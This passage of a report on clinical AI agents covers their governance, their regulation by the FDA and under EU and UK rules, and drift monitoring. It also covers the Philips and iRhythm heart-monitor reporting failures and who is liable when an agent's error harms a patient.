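The log can also show whether people review draft orders before approving them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter of an online handbook, criticizes "human-in-the-loop" for having become a "compliance phrase" in healthcare AI governance. If the log records how long each approver had a draft order open, the owner can see when a physician is approving dose changes after two seconds. The cause is more likely to be workload than carelessness, so the right response may be to give that physician fewer orders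 to approve.

Retiring an agent gets little attention, though *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, from the same handbook, includes it in the life cycle that somebody has to manage. Before switching off an agent for good, the owner should hand its open tasks to a person or another agent, such as the recovery agent's Friday check that the 74-year-old had her blood test. The hospital should then withdraw the agent's access to hospital systems, tell the patients and keep the logs. It also has to decide what monitoring patients still need, since those in TIM-HF2 gained no clear further benefit after their monitoring stopped.

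### Hyperscribe: the governance of one agent in use

Detailed results from governing a clinical agent are rare. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports some for Hyperscribe, an agent built into US company Canvas Medical's electronic health record. Hyperscribe converts audio of medical visits into structured chart updates. It doesn't monitor patients, but monitoring agents rely on records like those it helps write.

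The company monitors Hyperscribe in four ways:

- **Test cases:** clinicians write a rubric for each case, a list of what a good note must contain, and software scores the agent's notes against it.
- **Live feedback:** clinicians who use the agent report problems and successes.
- **Technical performance:** the team tracks speed and failures.
- **Cost:** the team tracks what the language models cost at each stage.

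Changes to the agent must go through controlled experiments on the test cases before release. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 feedback entries from three months of use, and some entries covered more than one theme.

| Theme | Entries | Example | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor chart entries | 42 | A treatment plan one sentence long | New method of detecting instructions, revised prompts, custom settings |
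| Praise | 26 | Better detail on medicines and allergies | None needed |
| Session controls | 22 | No way to stop a paused recording | Permanent play, pause and stop buttons |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | A near-transcript instead of a summary | Users can supply examples of the structure they want |
| Wrong speaker | 8 | A father's psychiatric problems in his daughter's history | Prompt that separates the speakers, new speech recognition |

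Wrong-speaker errors were among the least common complaints in the table, so a hospital that ranked problems only by number of complaints would have fixed the buttons first. But these errors may be the most dangerous, because a false psychiatric history can stay in a record for years and other agents may treat it as fact.

Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the process worked. The trend is encouraging, but there may have been very few entries each month. Eleven error reports among 14 entries would give the September figure, and six among 20 would give December's. The share of complaints also doesn't measure how often Hyperscribe made errors, because clinicians who gave up on it would have stopped complaining about it.

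The test cases suggest that newer language models did more for overall quality than feedback, which probably fixed particular annoyances. The median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, but it stayed at 83 to 84% for the first four, which included new prompts and a new data structure. It jumped with the fifth version, when the team moved to newer models. For a hospital, this means a vendor's change of model can matter more than months of local adjustment, and the next change could make things worse.

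The later versions still produced some very poor notes. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points, roughly the spread if one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored 95. Such failures don't show up in a median, so a hospital should also ask vendors for the worst results.

Technical monitoring similarly misses mistakes in a note's content. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, and automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. A note still counts as complete if it assigns a father's illness to his daughter.

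The clinicians who wrote the rubrics had the most trouble with treatment plans, including medication changes and follow-up. This is a concern for hospitals using monitoring agents, whose most consequential outputs are of this kind. Synthetic cases were also no substitute for real ones. Clinicians asked to tell them apart recognised 86% of the synthetic cases, partly because the speakers never interrupted each other. A silent trial on a hospital's own patients avoids this problem.

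Twenty clinicians spent a total of 919 hours on the rubrics and related work, about half a year's work for one full-time person. After that, testing a new version cost about $3,600 in computing, so retesting after every update is realistic. Tracking costs also helped, since sending simpler steps to smaller models cut costs by an estimated 20 to 30% without lowering the median score.

Four of the paper's nine authors work at the vendor, Canvas Medical, which had access that a hospital usually lacks. A hospital with agents from three vendors would need contracts that require each vendor to provide advance notice of model changes, test results for each version and access to the logs.

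### What the main guidance requires, and of whom

The AMA released a framework for AI agents in October 2026. Its principle is that agents must have evidence to support their use in clinical functions and must keep performing well (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The AMA is a professional association that doesn't license physicians or accredit hospitals, so no one is required to follow the framework.

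It is also in slight tension with the policies that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted at its annual meeting a few months earlier, which describe AI as an assistive tool and reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. The two are compatible if a physician sets the limits and the agent acts within them, but they are much harder to reconcile if the agent picks a treatment no physician has considered.

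In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued joint guidance on health care AI in general. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two bodies presented the guidance as voluntary, but it still influences hospitals because they may expect an accreditor's advice to become a requirement later.

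England has gone further by giving two NHS clinical safety standards for health software legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

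| Guidance | Main demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AMA framework, 2026 | Evidence before an agent takes on clinical tasks, and clear accountability | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, 2025 | Seven elements of responsible AI use | No |
| NHS DCB0129 | Manufacturer's hazard log and safety case | Yes, in England |
| NHS DCB0160 | Deploying organisation's hazard log and safety case | Yes, in England |

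The English standards are the most useful model for the 74-year-old's hospital, even if it is outside England. The hospital would record a hazard such as "diet agent recommends potassium to a patient on spironolactone" in a hazard log, with the control that prevents it and the person responsible. But the standards were written before agents were built on language models, and a safety case covers only the hazards its writers think of.

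Existing frameworks also don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy or what level of review is still meaningful, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*. A small clinic can avoid much of this difficulty by using agents that only inform and recommend. It would still need an owner, a trial run and a fallback for its agents, but it wouldn't need rules for agents that take actions themselves.

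### The implantable defibrillator as a precedent

Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators already treat patients autonomously. They monitor the heart's rhythm and deliver treatment, if necessary an electric shock, when they detect a dangerous one. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, argues that clinicians accepted these devices, even though they sometimes misread a rhythm, because their autonomy has firm limits. Clinicians program the zones in which the device acts, its treatments come in tiers, and clinicians can override it and later review what it detected and did. Manufacturers, clinicians and health systems each have defined responsibilities.

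The same design could work for the 74-year-old's diuretic. Her physician would set a target weight and two limits above it. If her weight passed the lower limit, the agent would ask about symptoms and request a second reading, and if it passed the upper one, the agent would alert a nurse. If the hospital later allowed the agent to act alone, a third tier could let it add one extra dose, up to a weekly maximum that only the physician could change.

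The comparison has limits, some of which Modi points out. New treatments have traditionally had to pass large randomised trials, whereas many clinical AI systems enter use after tests on past records. Clinicians may also be unable to follow how a complex model reached its decision. Modi therefore considers continuous monitoring after release essential for agents. Monitoring can't fully replace a trial, though, because without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether patients would have done as well without the agent.

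The case for autonomy is also weaker for most monitoring agents than for a defibrillator. A defibrillator has to act alone because a patient with a fatal rhythm may die before anyone arrives, while a patient who needs a diuretic can usually wait an hour for a nurse. The defibrillator also has a narrower task, which is to choose among a few treatments based mainly on the heart's electrical signals. Its programmed limits stay the same until a clinician changes them. A monitoring agent may have to interpret a patient's remark about weak legs, and its behaviour can change when the vendor updates the language model.

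Some agents are more like the defibrillator than others. UpDoc's insulin product, for example, uses fixed dosing software. A hospital could reasonably give a system like that more freedom than an agent whose language model chooses the treatment itself.

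## What do regulators require, and how are faults found after release?

Regulators base their requirements for an AI agent mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. An agent that changes drug doses is a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, while a diet coach may not be covered by device law at all. After release, regulators rely heavily on reports from manufacturers and hospitals, which are a poor way to find errors that nobody notices. In two US cases, heart monitoring services failed to tell physicians about some patients' dangerous rhythms for two years or more.

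### Why intended use matters

US law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, which includes diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators infer that purpose from labels, advertising and what the product does. The manufacturers of two agents that run on the same language model could therefore have very different legal duties. A device's manufacturer usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

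Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some software that advises clinicians. The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Even so, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance on software that advises clinicians keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

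The agency reissued that guidance with a minor correction on 29 January. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
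- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients or their families can't meet the third condition. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth, because the FDA believes clinicians will have too little time to check it and will be more prone to automation bias. The two guidance documents aren't legally binding, but they show how the agency intends to apply the law.

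### The three agents under US rules

The 74-year-old's **recovery agent** is the one that most clearly counts as a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that predicts hospital admission from daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure to help clinicians manage heart failure. The recovery agent does nearly the same thing. It would be a device even at a low level of autonomy, with a nurse making every decision.

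The FDA can treat otherwise identical software differently depending on how urgent its prediction is. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, as long as it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight.

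Whether the **medication agent** counts as a device depends more on its design. The FDA's examples of software outside device law include a program that shows clinicians the treatment options for a heart failure patient, based on guidelines and the stage of the disease. An agent that sends the patient a new dose is a device, much like the FDA's example of software that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. ADVOCATE's agents are also devices, because they are meant to change some prescriptions themselves.

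An agent that drafts a single dose for a physician to approve is harder to classify. Since January, the FDA has said it will not enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A recommendation to raise spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg would often not qualify, because a physician could reasonably keep the old dose or adjust another drug first.

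A simple potassium check might not need authorisation. The FDA does not regulate software as a medical device if it flags low potassium when a clinician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A warning about high potassium when a physician orders spironolactone would probably also qualify for this exemption. A supervisory agent that blocked the order by itself probably would not qualify, because it would replace the physician's judgement.

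The **diet agent** could avoid device rules if it is limited to general wellness. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives the example of software that tracks calories and supports a healthy eating plan, where the maker claims that a balanced diet may help people live well with high blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of low-risk lifestyle software. Software unrelated to disease is not a device, while software whose maker links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease may be one, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. In both cases, the maker avoids review before sale and the duty to report incidents.

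The agent would lose this protection if it set a sodium limit to treat the woman's heart failure or alerted a nurse when she exceeded it. But a general healthy-eating coach could still suggest a potassium salt substitute, which is dangerous for someone on spironolactone. If she were harmed, the coach's manufacturer might have no duty to tell the FDA. The FDA's test for low risk asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted or uses a technology that may be unsafe without specific controls, such as a laser. These criteria suit physical devices such as sunlamps better than advice whose danger depends on the patient's other medicines.

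### The same agents in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring, predicting or treating disease, but not if it is intended only for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs medical decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's functions is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger.

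The manufacturer of a device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess devices. The medication agent would probably be in class IIb or III because too much potassium can be fatal, and a physician's signature on each order would not exempt it.

Great Britain still uses classification rules based on an older EU directive, which put much software in the lowest class, class I. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. The UK regulator, the MHRA, plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices certified under EU law, and Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

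The table shows the likely result for each agent, although the manufacturer's exact claims could change it.

| Agent | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication agent that changes doses | Device | Class IIb or III | Device, possibly class I |
| Diet agent for general healthy eating | Not a device, or rules not enforced | Not a device | Not a device |
| Diet agent that manages heart failure | Device | Class IIa or higher | Device, possibly class I |
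| Recovery agent that warns of deterioration | Device | Class IIa or IIb | Class IIa or IIb |

The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that a notified body must assess as high-risk, and adds duties for them. Manufacturers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, design for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers planning a launch need to check which date is in force.

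A second proposal, from December 2025, would revise EU device law itself. It would keep most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices and leave the Commission to introduce equivalent ones through device law. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but AI devices could lack some protections until the Commission writes the new requirements.

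### Who must report what

Post-market monitoring means tracking a product's safety and performance after release. It includes data the manufacturer collects, but regulators depend most on reports of specific incidents.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm |
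| US hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| EU manufacturer | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Manufacturer selling in Great Britain | Serious incidents | The same as in the EU |

The British deadlines come from regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025. The regulations also require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan, review their data periodically and report significant upward trends in less serious incidents. EU law imposes similar duties. Trend reports are valuable for overseeing AI agents because many small errors may reveal a fault before anyone is badly hurt. The EU proposal of December 2025 would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days but keep the shorter deadlines.

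US physicians' offices are exempt from the reporting duty that applies to hospitals. If a small cardiology practice ran the 74-year-old's agents and she died after a missed warning, the practice could report the death to the FDA but would not have to. Reporting is also voluntary for patients and individual clinicians in the United States. In Britain, they can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

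### Philips: recordings that no technician reviewed

Philips runs a US service for patients who wear a heart monitor at home. The monitor sends electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to software that looks for abnormal rhythms. Technicians then review the recordings and tell the patient's physician about serious abnormal rhythms.

From July 2022 to July 2024, the software failed to pass some recordings to the technicians. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the rhythms involved included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. Some met the criteria for alerting the physician, but nobody alerted the physician. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. Such reports don't establish how many of those patients would have been unharmed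 if the service had worked.

According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the fault occurred because somebody had left a secondary analysis switched off in the software's configuration, which the agency classified as "use error". The company served 41,282 customers with one copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect patients across the country. AI agents that a vendor runs centrally have the same weakness.

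Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the end of the affected period. The FDA's notices don't explain how anyone discovered the fault. It would have been hard for physicians to spot, because they also receive no alert when a patient is healthy. Philips would probably have found it much sooner by sending an artificial recording of a dangerous rhythm through the whole system every day and checking that it reached a technician.

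The correction also left clinicians to log in to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should process again. Philips didn't contact the patients, and it put newly discovered urgent events in a summary report instead of sending them through its normal channels for urgent alerts. A physician who overlooked the letter could therefore miss a serious arrhythmia a second time.

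### iRhythm: a monitor that stopped transmitting

The Zio AT, a patch made by the US company iRhythm, records a patient's heart rhythm continuously and transmits selected events while the patient is wearing it. The company analyses the full recording afterwards. The patch could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected by its software. The FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) explains that once the patch reached the limit, physicians no longer received those events while the patient was wearing it.

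The instructions for physicians didn't mention the limit. Reports carried a small alert when a patch was near the limit, but nothing explained what the alert meant or what to do. Patients received no warning. According to their manual, a working patch and its transmitter don't flash or make a noise, so a silent patch that had stopped transmitting looked normal.

From June 2019 to the summer of 2022, iRhythm received 28 complaints about rhythms serious enough for a call to the physician that went unreported during wear because of the limit. FDA inspectors found these complaints when they visited the company in July and August 2022. One patient died after dangerous rhythms that the physician had asked to hear about immediately but learned of eight days later. A second patient also died. A third had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the customer said the report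 came a week late.

The FDA repeated the inspectors' main findings, which were not a final ruling, in its warning letter of 25 May 2023. iRhythm had argued that the limit was part of the design and so not a defect. The FDA replied that patches were supposed to reach the limit only rarely and were reaching it more often than expected. Neither the findings nor the letter proves that an earlier call would have saved the two patients, and a warning letter doesn't decide product liability.

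iRhythm also reported the deaths late. It learned of both on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to tell the FDA. The reports arrived after 334 and 404 days, both of them after the inspection. The company then reviewed 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and submitted 13 reports. The FDA identified two more complaints that iRhythm should have reported and had missed again. With about 77,000 complaints for each report, a company needs a reliable way to find the few that matter.

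The inspectors found a second way data failed to reach physicians. If a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system collected the recordings but nobody could read them, and the company had known this since at least 2017. In some cases, only billing or insurance details were missing. Even an accurate AI agent could fail in a similar way, for example if the vendor's software held back its alerts until a clinic had completed a contract form.

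| | Philips | iRhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Disabled step kept some recordings from technicians | Patch stopped sending events at a fixed limit |
| Duration | July 2022 to July 2024 | Complaints from 2019 until at least the 2022 inspection |
| Reported harm | 109 injuries, 2 deaths | 2 deaths, among 28 complaints of serious rhythms not reported in time |
| How it came to light | No explanation in the FDA's notices | Customer complaints, then an FDA inspection |

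In both cases, the main failure came after the software detected an abnormal rhythm. A hospital that checked only how accurately the software recognised rhythms would have found nothing wrong. The hospital also needs to check that each alert reaches somebody who can respond.

In October 2024, iRhythm announced the first of two new clearances it had sought for its changes to the device. By then the US Department of Justice was also investigating, according to Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*.

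### Errors that produce no report

Physicians could complain about the Zio AT because the full recording showed what they should have been told earlier. An agent's mistaken judgement may leave no such evidence. Suppose the 74-year-old's recovery agent dismisses a weight gain and she is admitted to hospital four days later. Patients with heart failure are often readmitted, so her physician may see nothing unusual. Unless somebody compares the admission with the agent's log, nobody will know there is a mistake to report.

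Gradual decline is even harder to notice. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* uses the term "silent failure" for a system that appears to work normally while becoming less useful to clinicians. Reporting schemes depend on somebody recognising a specific event, but if an agent used to miss one sick patient in ten and now misses one in four, each miss still looks like an isolated case.

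A low number of error reports is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The agent may make few errors, but staff may also fail to recognise them or be too busy to report them. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, because staff may have become better at reporting. To learn the error rate, a hospital or manufacturer has to check cases systematically, including those nobody has complained about.

### How to detect drift

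Drift is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model. A clinic might enrol sicker patients, for example, or a new brand of scale might record weight differently. One way to look for drift is to review bad outcomes and check whether the agent warned of them.

Suppose a group of clinics has 50 heart failure admissions a quarter among its monitored patients. For each admission, a nurse checks whether the agent flagged the patient during the previous week. When the agent was new, it flagged 90% of such patients, so the clinics expect about five unflagged admissions a quarter. They decide to investigate any quarter with ten or more.

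| Share of admissions the agent now flags | Average unflagged, of 50 | Chance of triggering an investigation in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no drift) | 5 | 2% |
| 85% | 7.5 | 21% |
| 75% | 12.5 | 84% |

The rule would cause a false alarm about once in ten years and would usually catch a large decline within three months. A small decline, to 85%, is harder to detect, and the clinics would have about a 61% chance of noticing it within a year. They could use a lower limit, but then they would investigate more false alarms.

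A small clinic with few admissions would learn very little from this check. The manufacturer can pool results from all its customers, which is a good reason to make it responsible for the analysis. It should also examine each hospital's results separately, since a problem with one hospital's scales could disappear in a national average.

The share of admissions that the agent flagged can understate its sensitivity, because good care keeps some flagged patients out of hospital. Suppose 100 patients are getting worse and the agent flags 90 of them. If staff keep 45 of those 90 out of hospital and all ten unflagged patients are admitted, the agent will have flagged 45 of the 55 admissions, or 82%. If staff later respond faster and prevent 60 admissions, the figure falls to 75%, even though the agent is as accurate as before. The nurse's review should therefore include some flagged patients who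 stayed at home.

Other checks find different problems. Running the agent every week on the same set of old cases can reveal a change in the model, but not in the patients. Tracking the share of readings that are missing or unusually high can expose a faulty device. Planted test cases can show whether alerts still reach the staff. A manufacturer needs to combine these checks, since the first two would probably not have detected the faults at Philips.

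In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how manufacturers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties.

### When the underlying model changes

An FDA clearance covers the device the manufacturer described and tested. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before selling the changed version. iRhythm adjusted a detection algorithm in September 2019 and judged that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA disagreed because the change could make the device miss or misidentify dangerous rhythms, and the company needed clinical data to show that it still worked. Selling the altered device without a new clearance was one of the violations in the warning letter.

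Replacing an agent's language model is usually a much larger change. The new model may be better on average but worse at a rare, dangerous task, and it may interpret the same instructions differently. The old clearance is no longer good evidence about the product in use, though it doesn't automatically lapse. The vendor has to assess the change and would probably need a new clearance in most cases where the model influences clinical decisions.

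In a predetermined change control plan, a device manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't need a new assessment.

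These plans work best when the manufacturer can predict the effects of a change, such as adjusting an alert threshold. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that they are less suited to systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models), whose behaviour may change in ways nobody planned for. A plan could still require every new model to pass a fixed test before release, but the test would have to be large. A new model that caught all 24 emergencies in the Sentinel test could still have a true sensitivity as low as 88%, at 95% confidence.

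Vendors can reduce the problem by refusing automatic updates and staying on one version of a model, but only while the model developer keeps that version available. When the developer retires it, the vendor may have to switch before the tests and the new clearance are ready. The vendor's contract with the developer should therefore guarantee enough notice to finish the tests and get the clearance.

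If an agent is not a medical device, its maker does not need FDA clearance to change it. The maker of a general diet coach, for example, could replace its model without telling the FDA, so the hospital would have to require notice of changes and run its own tests.

### TEMPO and ACCESS

The FDA is testing a different approach that lets some manufacturers offer devices before authorisation if they collect data on how well the devices work. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare model that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while clinicians in ACCESS use its device. These may include authorisation before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethics review that normally apply to studies of new devices.

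In return, the FDA looks for:

- evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients
- a plan to control risks and collect data on real-world performance
- performance goals and a plan for the statistical analysis
- interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events and new risks
- a timetable for applying for authorisation

Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says that ACCESS participants must obtain enhanced consent from patients who use a TEMPO device. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers for TEMPO in each of four clinical areas.

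The pilot is still at an early stage. The FDA began accepting statements of interest on 2 January 2026, and the first group of ACCESS participants started in July, according to the FDA. It announced the first TEMPO manufacturer on 22 July (FDA, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). The manufacturer, Dexcom, makes continuous glucose monitors and plans to offer a glucose health programme, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Dexcom Selected as First Manufacturer in FDA's Innovative Digital Health Outcomes Program*.

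Most of the 74-year-old's agents would not qualify for the pilot. The FDA lists high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and several other conditions, but not heart failure. It also excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to health, which probably rules out an agent that changes spironolactone doses by itself. An agent that coached her about high blood pressure under a clinician's supervision would be more likely to qualify.

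TEMPO could correct one weakness of incident reports, because manufacturers would collect results from all their patients, including those who never complain. But the FDA doesn't list a comparison group among the information it seeks. Without one, a fall in users' blood pressure wouldn't prove that the device caused it. Manufacturers could learn much more by randomly assigning clinics different start dates and comparing those using the device with those still waiting.

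## Who is accountable when an agent's error harms a patient?

People and organisations have to answer for an AI agent's errors, because an agent can't lose a licence or pay damages. An injured patient will usually find it easiest to sue the hospital or clinic, harder to sue the agent's vendor, and hardest to sue the developer of the language model. US courts have had few chances to decide how responsible each one is. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it was still unclear whether an AI company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mainly because few such claims seem to have been brought. In the EU, a new law gives patients stronger claims against software makers, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

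### Explaining, answering for conduct and paying

Accountability has three separate meanings in health care:

- **Explanation:** someone tells the patient what happened and why. In England, health care providers have a legal duty to do this after a serious safety incident, and to apologise.
- **Professional accountability:** a clinician answers to a licensing body, which can restrict or remove the right to practise.
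- **Compensation:** someone pays for the patient's losses, usually through a settlement or a court award.

A patient harmed by an error may get compensation, an admission of fault, or disciplinary action without getting the other two. A hospital may pay a settlement without admitting fault. A nursing board can discipline a nurse, but that brings the patient no money. If software acted alone, there may be nobody to discipline, because professional bodies license people, not software.

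Explanations depend heavily on the audit log, because running the agent again may not reproduce its mistake.

### What the injured patient would have to prove

Suppose the 74-year-old with heart failure collapses ten days after her physician approved a higher dose of spironolactone. The new dose and the diet agent's salt substitute together made her potassium dangerously high. Nobody arranged the blood test that was due within a week, and she now has lasting brain damage.

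To win a negligence claim against her physician, the patient must show that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful physician, and thereby caused her injury. Approving the dose was probably not negligent, since the drug's label allows it. The missing blood test is a better basis for a claim, but she must also prove that a test would have made a difference. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not".

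Suppose her losses come to $3 million. Under the usual standard, she can recover all of it if experts think a timely test would have prevented the injury in 60% of such cases, but nothing if they think 40%. In the 40% case, some US states would instead compensate her for the lost chance, which might bring her 40% of her losses, or $1.2 million. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the UK's highest court declined to allow such a claim for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

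She can sue the **hospital** on two grounds. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, although many US physicians are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. The hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals must maintain adequate equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee care and adopt adequate rules. She could argue that the hospital used three agents in her care without giving the diet agent her medicine list or making anyone responsible for the combined effects. This may be her best claim, because it concerns the decision that made the accident possible.

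If the patient sued an **agent vendor**, she would argue that its product was defective. In many US states she would have to identify a reasonable alternative design. She could easily do this for the diet agent, which could have asked about her medicines before suggesting potassium. The vendor might reply that it sold a healthy-eating coach and told the hospital not to use it for heart failure. If that is true, the hospital's decision to use it anyway becomes the main issue. The medication agent's vendor has a stronger defence because its product drafted a dose that the label permits.

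All three vendors could also argue that their agents worked as designed and that the danger came from the combination. The **model developer** has a similar defence. US law generally holds a component maker liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. A general-purpose model that writes plausible diet advice may meet neither condition, especially if the vendor never gave it the patient's medicine list.

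*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* predicts that responsibility will be relatively clear for narrow tools and harder to assign as more organisations contribute to a patient's care. Her case fits that prediction because she might have to sue six parties, each with lawyers and experts who blame the other five.

### If a nurse approved the dose, ignored an alert or never saw one

The table changes one fact at a time. In the first row, a nurse with authority to prescribe, instead of the physician, approved the dose. In the other two rows, the recovery agent raised an alert about the woman's weak legs and her new dose.

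| What happened | The nurse, and the hospital as employer | The hospital's own conduct | The vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approved the dose | Liable if a careful nurse would have asked more questions or booked the test | Liable if it gave the nurse too little time or information | Will argue that a professional made the decision |
| Nurse ignored the alert | Strong claim | Strong claim if nurses had more alerts than they could handle | Will argue that the product worked, unless its false alarms were excessive |
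| Nurse never saw the alert | Weak claim | Liable if nobody was on duty or the alert went to the wrong place | Liable if a software defect stopped the alert |

A claim against a nurse who ignored a correct alert is the easiest to prove, because there is a clear record that she was warned. But the same record may show that she had closed 90 false alerts that day, in which case the hospital's staffing or the product's design may be more to blame than she is.

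Experiments with mock jurors suggest how people might judge such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a physician whose patient was harmed after an AI system gave advice. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice made the physician look more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection.

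In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if there was no AI. A nurse who dismisses an agent's correct alert could face the same reaction. Participants tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital defending the nurse would want the agent's false alarm rate in evidence.

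Neither experiment involved nurses or agents that monitor patients at home. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

Ajagbe argues that existing law was not designed for clinicians who override a confident AI recommendation or fail to override a wrong one. The mock-jury results give clinicians a reason to follow the AI when in doubt. Doing so would be unfortunate, since clinicians already accept too many wrong recommendations.

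### Is software a product in US law?

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, which developed around physical goods. A maker of defective goods can be liable even if it was not negligent, while a supplier of services is normally liable only for negligence. Software has features of both goods and services.

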